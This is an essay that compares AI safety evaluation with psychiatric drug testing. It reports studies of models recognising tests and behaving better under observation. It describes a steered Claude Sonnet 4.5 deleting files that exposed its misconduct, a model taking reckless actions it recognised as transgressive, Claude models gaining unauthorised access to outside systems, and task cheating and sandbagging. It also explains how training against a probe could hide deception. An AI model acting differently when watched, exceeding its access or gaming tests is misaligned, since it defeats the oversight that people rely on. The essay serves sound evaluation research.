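Anthropic includes evidence from models' internal activity in its system cards, but it has given other reasons for several major decisions in 2026. In April, it kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of a large increase in capabilities. In September, it raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment because of incidents in cybersecurity tests.

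The June system card for Claude Mythos 5 contains a more direct test of whether an internal finding can stop a release. The model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task. Anthropic released it even though the company's interpretability analyses indicated that the model recognised these actions as transgressive while taking them. The actions alone did not show this, and it makes an innocent mistake a less likely explanation for them.

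By November, Anthropic was reporting an internal measurement as a score. The judge that rated Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts relied on an AI investigator's readings of the model's internal activity. In 43% of transcripts, the rating indicated that the model had recognised a test and let this affect a choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that the system card barely estimates how much the model's behaviour changed as a result. Without such an estimate, nobody can say whether 43% counts as a failure.

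Internal findings may have influenced these decisions in ways a summary does not record. But none of these examples shows an internal reading outweighing good behavioural results, as a bad hERG result can. Barez and colleagues are likewise unsure whether current methods can deal with the most serious failures that behavioural tests miss.

### Checking a marker against outcomes

Researchers could trust the hERG test because they could compare its results with known outcomes in people. They knew of families with faulty channels, patients who had developed torsades, and drugs with long records of safe or dangerous use. Those records also revealed the test's false alarms, which CiPA set out to reduce.

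Most tests of interpretability tools use faults that researchers planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that these faults usually come from narrow fine-tuning, and it is unclear whether a tool that finds them will also find behaviour that arises naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues share this concern, because narrow fine-tuning may leave traces that are unusually easy to read.

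Changing a compound to pass the hERG test also differs from training a model to pass a probe. Chemists who alter a molecule so that it no longer blocks the channel remove one cause of the arrhythmia. A probe, however, may respond to something that only accompanies deception. Training a model until the probe stops responding could remove that sign and leave the deception in place, so developers would need a separate test that they had not used in training.

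OpenAI has counted common faults in its models' conversations with users, and a developer could record a probe's forecast before release and compare it with such counts afterwards. This would work for frequent faults such as calculator hacking, but not for sabotage or other rare, severe harms, for which developers have very few real cases. A developer that withheld a model because of a probe's forecast would also not find out how the model would have behaved in public use.

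Developers can partly get around this last problem by testing new probes on older models. They have records of how these models behaved with millions of users, and can still run probes on any whose weights they have kept. If a probe flagged a model as unsafe despite a long and well-monitored record of safe use, the result would probably be a false positive, like the hERG test's result for verapamil.

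## Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the subject that recognises a test

Terfenadine blocks the hERG channel in a laboratory dish just as it does in a patient at home, because a molecule cannot detect that it is in a trial. An AI model processes everything in its prompt, including any sign that the situation is artificial, and its answer may depend on that sign. This is the strongest objection to comparing AI evaluation with drug testing. In the first mapping, where the model is the drug, the drug may be safer in trials than in ordinary use.

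### The objection as an argument

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or internal, that it is in a test. The objection has three premises.

1. A behavioural test forecasts use only if the model behaves in the test much as it does in use.
2. Some models can distinguish tests from use.
3. Some of those models behave differently when they recognise a test.

The first premise is slightly too strong. The conditioned avoidance test had high predictive validity, even though a rat crossing a box is nothing like a patient with psychosis, because the relation between the two held from one drug to the next. A developer could likewise correct for a gap between tests and use if the gap were known and stable. But evaluation awareness has changed a lot from one model to the next, so a correction based on the last model may not work for the new one.

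The damage to a forecast depends on how often the model recognises a test and how much its behaviour then changes. Suppose it recognises a share *q* of the tests, misbehaves at rate *m*₁ when it does, and misbehaves at rate *m*₀ otherwise:

rate in tests = *q* × *m*₁ + (1 − *q*) × *m*₀

If the model recognises 80% of tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves 5% of the time otherwise, it will misbehave in 1% of all tests. Users' requests do not look like tests, so it will misbehave in 5% of them.

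A tester could discard every run in which the model mentions a test. Suppose the model recognises the test in 800 of 1,000 runs and misbehaves only in the other 200, 10 times. If it mentions the test whenever it recognises one, those 200 runs remain and give the correct rate of 5%. If it mentions the test in only half of the runs where it recognises one, 600 runs remain and the estimate falls to 1.7%, so unstated recognition matters as much as stated recognition.

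### Whether models can distinguish tests from use

The simplest way to check the second premise is to ask the model. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed leading models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models classified them well above chance. This shows that the models can tell tests from real use when asked, but a model with that ability may not have considered the question while doing the original task.

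Internal activity provides a second kind of evidence. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt told the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. In all six open-weight models, the probe separated real conversations from benchmark questions with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. At least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that the model was aware of being tested, and the probe's score for a prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention a test in its answer.

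Such probes may detect question layout rather than awareness. Benchmark questions tend to have a distinctive layout, and *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) found that probes responded overwhelmingly to it and failed on free-form prompts. A model that behaved differently whenever it saw an exam layout would still mislead testers, but it would be wrong to say it had recognised a test.

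The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, has measured both what models mention unprompted and what they can identify when asked. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (September 2025) contains the first comparison in the table, and Donnelly and colleagues report the second.

| Models compared | Mentioned a test unprompted | Identified tests when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, then Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5%, then 16.6% | Little change |
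| Opus 4.5, then Opus 4.6 | 11.0%, then 2.3% | 12.5%, then 45.5% |

Sonnet 4.5 mentioned tests far more often than Sonnet 4 but was no better at identifying them. Opus 4.6 identified tests far more often than Opus 4.5 but mentioned them less, so a developer who counted only the mentions would have concluded that Opus 4.6 was less aware of tests than Opus 4.5.

*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that evaluation awareness in leading Chinese models rose from almost none to nearly the level of American models within a few months. The second premise is therefore well supported for leading models, although nobody has a reliable count of how often a given model recognises a test.

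### The steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better than earlier models on tests of misaligned behaviour and commented more often that a situation looked like a test. In one case, a simulated user kept reversing a political opinion as soon as the model questioned it. Sonnet 4.5 replied that people do not change their minds that way and that it suspected a test. Comments or refusals of this kind appeared in about 13% of transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit, mostly in unusual or implausible scenarios.

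Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception, found no deception by Sonnet 4.5 in some tasks where comparison models deceived up to 12% of the time. But it referred unambiguously to being in a test in 58% of cases, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1. Apollo could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the low rate of deception.

Anthropic then tried to find out what the model would do if it did not recognise the tests.

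1. Researchers compared an early version of the model with the final one, using a sparse autoencoder. On tests of misalignment, features related to fake or fictional content were among those whose activity had risen most.
2. They chose 14 internal directions that might support evaluation awareness. Ten were features. The other four came from pairs of contrasting statements, such as one calling a scenario fictional and one calling it real.
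3. They steered the model away from one direction at a time while it responded to 100 invented scenarios, each of which gave it an opportunity to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself.
4. They repeated this with ten random features as a control.

Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test in more than 80% of the scenarios and misbehaved in none. Steering away from any of the 14 directions made it mention tests much less. For some directions it also began to misbehave, in at most 8–9% of scenarios, though for most the rate was 1–5% or zero. Steering with the random features reduced mentions of tests by less and caused no misbehaviour, so the result was not simply due to disrupting the model.

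The effect varied between sets of tests.

| Test set | Mentioned a test, unsteered | Misbehaved, unsteered | Misbehaved, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The samples are small, so a result of 0 in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and 8 in 100 with a rate of about 4% to 15%. The highest of 14 results is also likely to overstate the effect of that direction. Even so, the increase is too large to dismiss, and it appeared again in a separate set of 50 audits with several messages each.

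One example suggests that recognising a test can affect the model's behaviour even when the model doesn't mention it. In a scenario where company files would expose the model's own misconduct, Sonnet 4.5 refused to delete them and did not mention a test. When researchers steered its activations away from the direction associated with testing, it deleted the files.

Anthropic found no sign that the model was trying to fool its testers. The steered model mostly went along with harmful instructions and did not pursue aims of its own. Anthropic suspects that recognising a test makes the model give more weight to its ethical principles. That would be less alarming than deception, but the tests would still underestimate the risk in real use.

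### What steering changes besides awareness

A direction that represents evaluation awareness may also represent something else that affects behaviour. Anthropic thought this unlikely for Sonnet 4.5, because none of the contrasting statements mentioned good or bad conduct, but could not rule it out.

Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) studied the link between mentioning a test and refusing requests in QwQ-32B, an open-weight model, in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*. They identified the 5,000 neurons, the smallest units of the network, whose activity changed most when the model's reasoning mentioned a test. When they held each of these neurons at its average activity for other text, the model almost stopped mentioning tests. It also refused fewer harmful requests, even in runs where it would not have mentioned a test without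 the intervention.

The researchers then repeated the experiment but preserved the part of the neurons' output that directly promotes refusal. Mentions of tests stayed rare, but about half of the lost refusals returned, so roughly half of the original drop came from weakening refusal directly. The loss of written mentions explained only 4–10% of the drop.

That proportion may not apply to Sonnet 4.5, which is a different model and faced different tests. But Feng and colleagues give good reason not to read 8–9% as the rate at which Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave if it believed a scenario was real. The true rate could be lower, because steering may have weakened good behaviour directly, or higher, because steering may not have removed all of the model's awareness that it was being tested.

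### How much behaviour changes in newer models

Several later results suggest that the effect is usually small. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites earlier research in which only 5 of 25 models showed a compliance gap of more than 1%. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than its predecessors, and that its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use. However, Anthropic also reported that the effects on behaviour had so far been modest.

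The effect can also make a model look worse. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that models may comply more readily with a harmful request when nothing real seems to be at stake. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, where an agent must decide how to respond to a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six made the right decision less often in the tests.

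Hsu and Arnesen, who work at OpenAI, also changed what they told the models. Telling them that the task was an evaluation made no significant difference. Stating the correct purpose of the test raised the success rate substantially, and stating a wrong purpose lowered it. The gap between tests and use was largest in the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. How a model interprets a test's purpose may therefore matter more than whether it recognises the test.

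In a small experiment that seems to contradict this, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one sentence to a task designed to tempt models into cheating, saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. But the sentence also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so both results could have the same explanation. peralice calls the work tentative, and the comparison covers a single task.

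Anthropic's internal scores for test awareness also rose, from 32% of audit transcripts for Opus 5 to 43% for Mythos 5.2, according to cheema. The scores show that awareness often plays some part in the model's choices, but not whether it makes the results look better or worse.

Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned tests so often. Anthropic still publishes assessments, but its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

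The third premise is therefore true of some models in some tests, but it does not support a general rule that models behave well in tests and badly in use.

A model's actions can also have real consequences when it has been told it is in a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. A model that is careful only when it believes a situation is real would be dangerous in such a case. Anthropic therefore asks Claude, in its published principles, to behave consistently whether or not it suspects a test, and as if the consequences may be real.

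### How pharmacology deals with subjects that react

Drug testers have also had to deal with subjects that react to the test. A rat may freeze or become more active because a stranger has picked it up, which is one reason to record rats in their home cages. Patients may feel better because they expect a treatment to work, and doctors may see the improvement they hope for. Feng and colleagues compare evaluation awareness with two effects from human studies. In the Hawthorne effect, people change their behaviour because someone is observing them. Demand characteristics are cues that let participants guess what a study is about and act accordingly. The results from Hsu and Arnesen look more like a response to demand characteristics.

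Pharmacologists deal with these reactions mainly by comparison. Some patients receive the drug and others a placebo, an inactive substance that looks the same. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor the people who rate them know who received which. If *D* is the effect of the drug and *T* is everything that comes from taking part in the trial, the comparison removes *T*:

(*D* + *T*) − *T* = *D*

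If 50% of patients improve on the drug and 30% on the placebo, the drug accounts for 20 percentage points. Patients know they are in a trial, but the comparison still works if being in the trial affects both groups equally. Janssen's eight psychiatrists had no placebo group for comparison when they judged haloperidol.

Part of this transfers easily to AI. A developer can hide from a grader, whether human or AI, which model wrote an answer, and so prevent the grader from favouring the new one. Hiding the treatment from the subject makes no sense in the first mapping, however, because the model is the treatment. Nor is there an obvious placebo. The usual substitute is an earlier model that takes the same tests, but each model may react to them differently. If *A* and *B* are the two models' rates of misbehaviour in use, and *T*ₐ and *T*ᵦ are the changes that the test causes in each, the comparison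 gives:

(*A* + *T*ₐ) − (*B* + *T*ᵦ) = (*A* − *B*) + (*T*ₐ − *T*ᵦ)

The last term disappears only if both models react equally. In Anthropic's 100 invented scenarios, Sonnet 4 misbehaved about 11% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 never did, an apparent improvement of about 11 percentage points. With the most effective steering, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 8–9% of the time, which would leave an improvement of only 2 or 3 points. On the research sabotage tests, by contrast, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more than 40% of the time and the steered Sonnet 4.5 did so only a few per cent of the time, so most of the improvement remained. The comparison is rough because Anthropic did not steer Sonnet 4 in the same way.

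In a drug trial, *T* comes from the patient and the rater, whose beliefs don't change the molecule's chemical action, whereas in an AI test it comes from the thing being tested. The objection is weaker in the second mapping, where the model is the brain and a prompt or fine-tuning is the drug, because the model is then like a patient, who can also recognise a trial. Researchers can fine-tune one copy of the model on suspect data and another on harmless data, then give both the same tests. But the fine-tuning may itself change how readily the model recognises a test, much as side effects can reveal to patients that they are taking the drug.

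AI developers can also make a test closely resemble ordinary use. Doctors mostly lack this option, because patients have to consent to a trial and so doctors cannot ethically hide it from them. OpenAI builds tests from real conversations, and Anthropic used a filter to reject implausible scenarios in its audit of Sonnet 4.5. Without the filter, the model's scores for evaluation awareness were about 25% higher. More realistic detail may not be enough, however. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* (2026) found that awareness depended on how plausible the task was, not how realistic the scenario was. This makes extreme behaviour particularly difficult to test, because a plausible version of an extraordinary temptation is hard to write, and records of real use contain few to copy.

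### What internal evidence adds

More behavioural testing of the same kind reduces random error but not this bias. If Anthropic had tested Sonnet 4.5 on 10,000 of the invented scenarios instead of 100, it would have estimated more precisely how the model behaves when it usually recognises a test. Comparing tests with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, exposes the bias and requires no access to the model's internals. This comparison is the better evidence for common situations, but it needs comparable cases from real use, which a developer will not have for rare and severe misbehaviour.

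In steering, researchers change a model's internal activity while keeping the scenario the same, so a change in behaviour cannot be due to a change in the prompt. Pharmacologists have no equivalent, since they cannot switch off a patient's belief that a trial is under way. Steering Sonnet 4.5 showed that its perfect score depended partly on activity linked to recognising tests, which researchers could not have learned from the score alone.

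Internal tools are much less useful for deciding whether a model recognised one particular test. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a symbol to its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, then compared the tools' results against that label. Ten probes and two newer kinds of tool all failed to recover the label reliably, even though the model relied on fairly obvious cues. A tester therefore cannot yet use such tools to find and discard the runs in which a model recognised a test without saying so.

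Steering results are also easier to interpret when behaviour changes than when it doesn't. If misbehaviour rises when researchers suppress evaluation awareness but not when they suppress random features, the developer has a reason to distrust the original score. If nothing changes, as in the tests of financial crimes, the model may be well behaved, or the researchers may have suppressed the wrong activity.

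## Lithium, xanomeline and emraclidine, where observation and theory disagreed

Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed that examining a model's internals can expose a misleading test score. Knowledge of mechanism has a more mixed record in psychiatry. Doctors have prescribed lithium for decades without a settled account of how it works. More recently, emraclidine, which was designed around a theory, failed where xanomeline had succeeded. Xanomeline was a cruder drug, and its value was discovered by accident in a trial for another disease. These drugs fit the first mapping, in which the AI model corresponds to the drug.

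### Lithium

In the 1940s the Australian psychiatrist John Cade suspected that a toxin in the body caused mania. He injected guinea pigs with urine from manic patients, then tested uric acid, using its lithium salt because it dissolves easily. The animals became lethargic, and lithium carbonate alone had the same effect. Cade took some himself, gave it to ten manic patients, and reported in 1949 that all ten had improved. Nobody found the toxin, and the guinea pigs' lethargy may have been a sign of lithium poisoning. But placebo-controlled trials later confirmed the benefit, and the FDA approved lithium for mania in 1970.

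Researchers know several enzymes that lithium inhibits, but they still disagree about which of them, if any, explains its effect on mood. Doctors usually aim for a blood level of about 0.6 to 1.0 millimoles per litre, and poisoning becomes likely above about 1.5. They manage this risk with regular blood tests, as they do with clozapine. For this they need to know which level predicts harm, but not how lithium causes it.

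American law does not require companies to explain how a new drug works. Since 1938 they have had to show that it is safe, and since 1962 they have also had to show in well-controlled studies that it is effective. But in 2014 the US National Institute of Mental Health announced that it would stop funding clinical trials that made no attempt to find a treatment's mechanism. The chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar objected in Scientific American's *Why the new NIH guidelines for psychiatric drug testing worry me*. He would welcome explanations, but thought that researchers knew too little about the brain to start from mechanisms, and that the rule might slow the discovery of new drugs.

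### Xanomeline

The drug company Eli Lilly developed xanomeline in the early 1990s to improve thinking in people with Alzheimer's disease. It mainly activates M1 and M4, two of the five types of muscarinic receptor. *Targeting muscarinic receptors for treating schizophrenia* (Paul and Yohn, 2026) describes the main trial, in which 343 patients took a placebo or one of three doses for six months. Cognition improved only modestly, and about half the patients on the highest dose dropped out because of side effects, mostly nausea and vomiting. But patients with hallucinations or delusions improved markedly within two or three weeks.

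Paul and Potter (2023), in *Finding new and better treatments for psychiatric disorders*, concede that Lilly had not specified this effect as an outcome in advance and that it would not pass strict statistical scrutiny. But it was striking enough to justify a placebo-controlled trial in 20 people with schizophrenia, which also had a positive result.

The side effects then held the drug back until about 2010, when researchers at PureTech Health and Karuna Therapeutics found a way to reduce them. Xanomeline causes nausea by activating muscarinic receptors outside the brain, so the researchers combined it with trospium, a bladder drug that blocks these receptors but barely enters the brain. This roughly halved the side effects. In three trials, the combination reduced the symptoms of schizophrenia by 0.61 to 0.71 standard deviations more than placebo did. The FDA approved it in September 2024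 as Cobenfy. A later trial, which added it to patients' existing antipsychotics, narrowly failed. Paul and Yohn have past ties to Karuna, but the three successful trials were double-blind and their results agreed closely.

Xanomeline is only a partial success for the black-box method. Observation showed what the drug was good for, but the compound came from a theory about receptors, and researchers used knowledge of where those receptors lie to solve the problem of nausea. A company that followed Janssen's rule in the 1960s would probably have rejected it, because it does not cause catalepsy.

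### Emraclidine

Drug designers next tried to identify the receptor responsible and make a more selective drug. M4 was a strong candidate, because activating it in animals reduces the release of dopamine. Emraclidine strengthens the M4 receptor's response to its natural signalling molecule and hardly affects the other four types. In an early trial it did about as well as xanomeline, with effect sizes of 0.68 and 0.59 at two doses, according to *Xanomeline–Trospium Validates Muscarinic Agonism as an Effective Non-Dopaminergic Treatment for Schizophrenia*. In November 2024 its owner, AbbVie, announced that two larger trials had found no significant benefit over placebo.

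Lyman and McCutcheon read emraclidine's failure as a hint that M1 also contributes to xanomeline's effect. Paul and Yohn think the doses may have been too low or the trials poorly run, and AbbVie is now testing higher doses. Another drug, direclidine, activates M4 directly. At 20 mg a day it beat placebo by 7.5 points on the standard symptom scale, but three higher doses showed no statistically significant benefit. The 20 mg result suggests that activating M4 alone can help, though one success in four doses could be luck.

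Paul and Potter describe this as a general problem. For many failed psychiatric drugs, nobody confirmed that enough of the drug reached its target in the brain, so the trials may not have tested the theory. For antipsychotics, researchers could check this with scans of dopamine receptor occupancy.

Activating both M1 and M4 does not guarantee success either. MapLight's drug does this and, like Cobenfy, includes a second ingredient that blocks effects outside the brain. In animal tests it worked at a tenth of xanomeline's dose or less, though the way the researchers gave xanomeline may have put that drug at a disadvantage. Bell (2026) reports in *MapLight dives despite positive data for schizophrenia drug* that the company's shares fell by more than 66% in July after a positive trial, probably because investors thought the results weaker than Cobenfy's. A share price is poor evidence about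 a drug, but the fall suggests that the animal results had raised expectations too far.

Geerts and Barrett (2019), in *Neuronal Circuit-Based Computer Modeling as a Phenotypic Strategy for CNS R&D*, describe a longer run of such failures. From about 1990, companies designed highly selective drugs for schizophrenia and Alzheimer's disease, and nearly all of these drugs failed. They suspect that acting on one receptor shifts the brain's circuits too little, whereas most of the older drugs acted on many receptors at once. Geerts and Barrett are promoting their own alternative, computer models of those circuits, but acknowledge other possible causes, such as badly chosen doses and patients.

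### Counting discoveries

Vincent, Nueda and colleagues (2022), in *Phenotypic Drug Discovery*, trace renewed interest in screening by effect to a count published in 2011. It covered first-in-class drugs (those that work in a new way) that the FDA approved between 1999 and 2008. A later count extended the period to 2013 and reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

| | Approved 1999–2008 | Approved 1999–2013 |
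|---|---|---|
| First-in-class drugs | 75 | 113 |
| Found from a chosen target | 17 small molecules | 45 small molecules and 33 biologics |
| Found without a chosen target | 28 small molecules | 33 |

Much of the disagreement comes from definitions. The comparison of 28 with 17 leaves out 25 biologics, such as antibodies, which companies normally design for a known target. Including them would put drugs developed from a chosen target ahead, by 42 to 28. The later count also defined screening by effect more strictly. Only 8 of its 33 drugs came from testing large numbers of compounds without a target in mind, while the other 25 came from compounds whose effects were already known. Timing also matters because all but four of the 33 originated before 1985, when the tools for working from a target were only just becoming available. The people who made the later count all worked for the drug company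 Novartis.

The counts leave out failed projects, so they can't show which method is more likely to succeed. If the 28 drugs came from 500 projects and the 17 from 200, for example, the method that produced fewer drugs would have the higher success rate, 8.5% compared with 5.6%.

The quality of the test may matter more than the choice between the two methods. *The value of translational biomarkers to phenotypic assays* argues that many successful screens measured something researchers already knew would carry over to patients. *Useful Fictions or Distorting Frames?* (Shaywitz, 2026) summarises the view of Jack Scannell, an analyst of drug research, that a slightly more predictive test can be worth more than running many more compounds through a worse one.

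### Ulotaront

Ulotaront came from a modern version of the black-box screen. A system called SmartCube records a mouse's behaviour with cameras and sensors, and software compares the pattern with those produced by known psychiatric drugs. Ulotaront resembled an antipsychotic but did not block D2 receptors. Researchers linked its effect mainly to another receptor, TAAR1. In 2022 Vincent and colleagues listed it among the notable successes of screening by effect, but in July 2023 its developers announced that both of its large trials had failed.

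Hsu, Hung and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory of efficacy and safety across ulotaront dose levels in schizophrenia*, combined all three placebo-controlled trials.

| Trial | Patients | Fall in symptom score on placebo | Fall on ulotaront |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 4 weeks | 245 | 9.7 | 17.2 (50 or 75 mg) |
| DIAMOND 1, 6 weeks | 435 | 19.3 | 16.9 (50 mg), 19.6 (75 mg) |
| DIAMOND 2, 6 weeks | 464 | 14.3 | 16.4 (75 mg), 18.1 (100 mg) |

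Patients on ulotaront improved about as much in the large trials as in the first one, but patients on placebo improved far more. The pooled benefit at 100 mg was 0.23 standard deviations, roughly a third of xanomeline's. Ulotaront may be a weak drug, or the placebo response may have hidden a larger effect.

The mouse screen found a compound with antipsychotic-like effects and a new mechanism, as its designers intended. But both that compound and emraclidine, which was developed from a theory, failed in later trials after promising early results in patients. Xanomeline's effect, by contrast, was first seen in people, in a six-month trial. One success and two failures cannot settle which method is better, but they are a reason to ask how close a test is to treating real patients before asking whether it examines the drug's mechanism.

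### Reading a cause back from an effect

Aspirin relieves headaches, but a lack of aspirin does not cause them. Inferring the cause of an illness from its treatment is an easier mistake to make with dopamine, because antipsychotics block dopamine receptors and relieve psychosis, while amphetamine releases dopamine and can bring psychosis on. Many researchers concluded that excess dopamine causes schizophrenia, but blocking dopamine could also help if the fault lay elsewhere and dopamine only transmitted its effects.

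Suppose a drug that blocks dopamine has a 90% chance of relieving psychosis if excess dopamine is the cause, and a 60% chance if something else is. Someone who thought the two explanations equally likely, and then learned that the drug works, should raise the probability of the dopamine explanation only from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%.

Better evidence came from measurements that did not depend on the drugs' benefits. Lyman and McCutcheon describe brain scans showing that people with schizophrenia make and release more dopamine in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, even if they have never taken an antipsychotic. Patients also appeared to have changes in the receiving cells, but these turned out to result from earlier treatment. The dopamine theory therefore still explains hallucinations and delusions in many patients, but not lost motivation or poor concentration. Xanomeline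 does not refute it, because activating M4 probably reduces dopamine release indirectly.

AI researchers can make the same mistake under the second mapping, where steering or training corresponds to the drug. If steering along an "honesty" direction makes a model lie less, the direction might be making the model more cautious in general, so the result doesn't show that the model had an internal honesty setting that was too low. When Feng and colleagues suppressed neurons linked to mentioning tests, for example, about half of the drop in refusals came from weakening refusal directly.

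In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues used a standard method to find the layers of a language model where a fact seemed to be stored, then changed the model's weights to replace the fact. Edits to other layers often worked just as well, so a successful edit was not evidence that the fact had been stored in the edited layer.

Some inferences of this kind are sound. In the sandbagging game that Taylor and colleagues ran, training a model on a single correct answer restored an ability it had hidden. One example is very unlikely to teach a whole subject, so the model almost certainly had the ability already. The result does not show why the model had been performing badly.

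### Four views on explaining AI models

The philosopher Alex John London uses lithium as one of his examples in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). He argues that doctors often do not know why treatments work and that medical theories are often wrong, so doctors should prefer an accurate system that nobody can explain to a less accurate one they can explain. Emraclidine supports his argument, since it did not work despite a good explanation of why it should. But lithium has not changed since 1949, and doctors have had decades to learn its dangers. AI developers replace a model within months, and evidence about the old model may not apply to the new one.

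Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that a poor explanation can be worse than none. A heat map may show which part of a chest X-ray influenced a diagnosis, but not what the system found there. Doctors fill the gap with their own assumptions and may trust a wrong answer more. The researchers recommend thorough validation instead. Their objection is strong against showing doctors such explanations as a reason to trust a single diagnosis, but weaker against experiments that change a model's internal activity and measure the result. They also accept that explanations can help developers find faults.

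In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that a model might learn to deceive people or seek power, and that its behaviour might not reveal this. Developers cannot validate a model against a catastrophe that has never happened, so they need to see what it is computing. He hoped that interpretability would reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. As evidence he cites exercises in which teams looked for a planted fault, some of them using interpretability tools. His argument shows why developers need such a method, but not that interpretability will meet that need in time. In AuditBench, the best tools did not use the model's internals.

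In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, points out that current tools leave part of a model's activity unexplained and that failing to find deception does not prove its absence. He thinks black-box methods are unreliable too, and recommends using interpretability as one layer of defence among several.

The value of an extra layer depends on how often it misses the same cases as the others. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20% of deceptive models and a probe misses 40%. If their failures are independent, 8% of deceptive models escape both (0.2 × 0.4). If the probe misses every deceptive model that passes the behavioural tests, 20% escape both and the probe adds nothing. Nanda's proposal is the most convincing of the four, but developers would have to measure this overlap, and planted faults may not measure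 it reliably.

The four writers disagree less than the titles of their pieces suggest. London and Ghassemi write about medical systems, whose answers doctors can check against what happens to patients. Amodei and Nanda are mainly concerned with deception, and nobody has comparable records for that. London's argument is hard to answer when developers can observe outcomes, but when they can't, good test results may mean little and even weak internal evidence is worth having.

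### When mechanism can replace a large trial

In November 2025 two senior FDA officials, Vinay Prasad and Martin Makary, proposed a "plausible mechanism" pathway for diseases too rare for ordinary trials. Their model was the treatment of KJ Muldoon, a baby with a genetic disease that lets ammonia build up in the blood. Doctors in Philadelphia gave him a gene-editing treatment designed for his mutation. Afterwards he could eat more protein and needed less medication. No company could run a large trial of that treatment, because hardly anyone else has the same mutation. In February 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on using the approach for individualised treatments.

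The proposal has five conditions.

1. Doctors have identified the specific abnormality that causes the disease.
2. The treatment acts on that abnormality or on something close to it.
3. Researchers know how the disease progresses without treatment.
4. Tests confirm that the treatment changed its target.
5. Patients improve.

Knowing the mechanism removes the need for a large trial here, but researchers still have to see patients get better. The third condition removes the need for a control group, because if a disease almost always gets worse, a few clear recoveries are strong evidence. Schizophrenia does not meet that condition, since symptoms rise and fall and patients on placebo often improve. It does not meet the first either, because nobody has found a single abnormality that causes it. Emraclidine's mechanism was plausible, but it could not have replaced the drug's trials.

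An AI developer might meet similar conditions for a single known fault. If poisonous fish recipes in the training data made a model dangerous, the developer could remove them, retrain the model from an earlier version, and check that the bad answers had stopped. The developer would know the cause independently of the repair and could compare the repaired model with the faulty one. Approving a whole model on internal evidence is a much larger step, because the developer would have to know the causes of faults nobody has yet seen, and for sabotage or deception may have no record of untreated cases for comparison.
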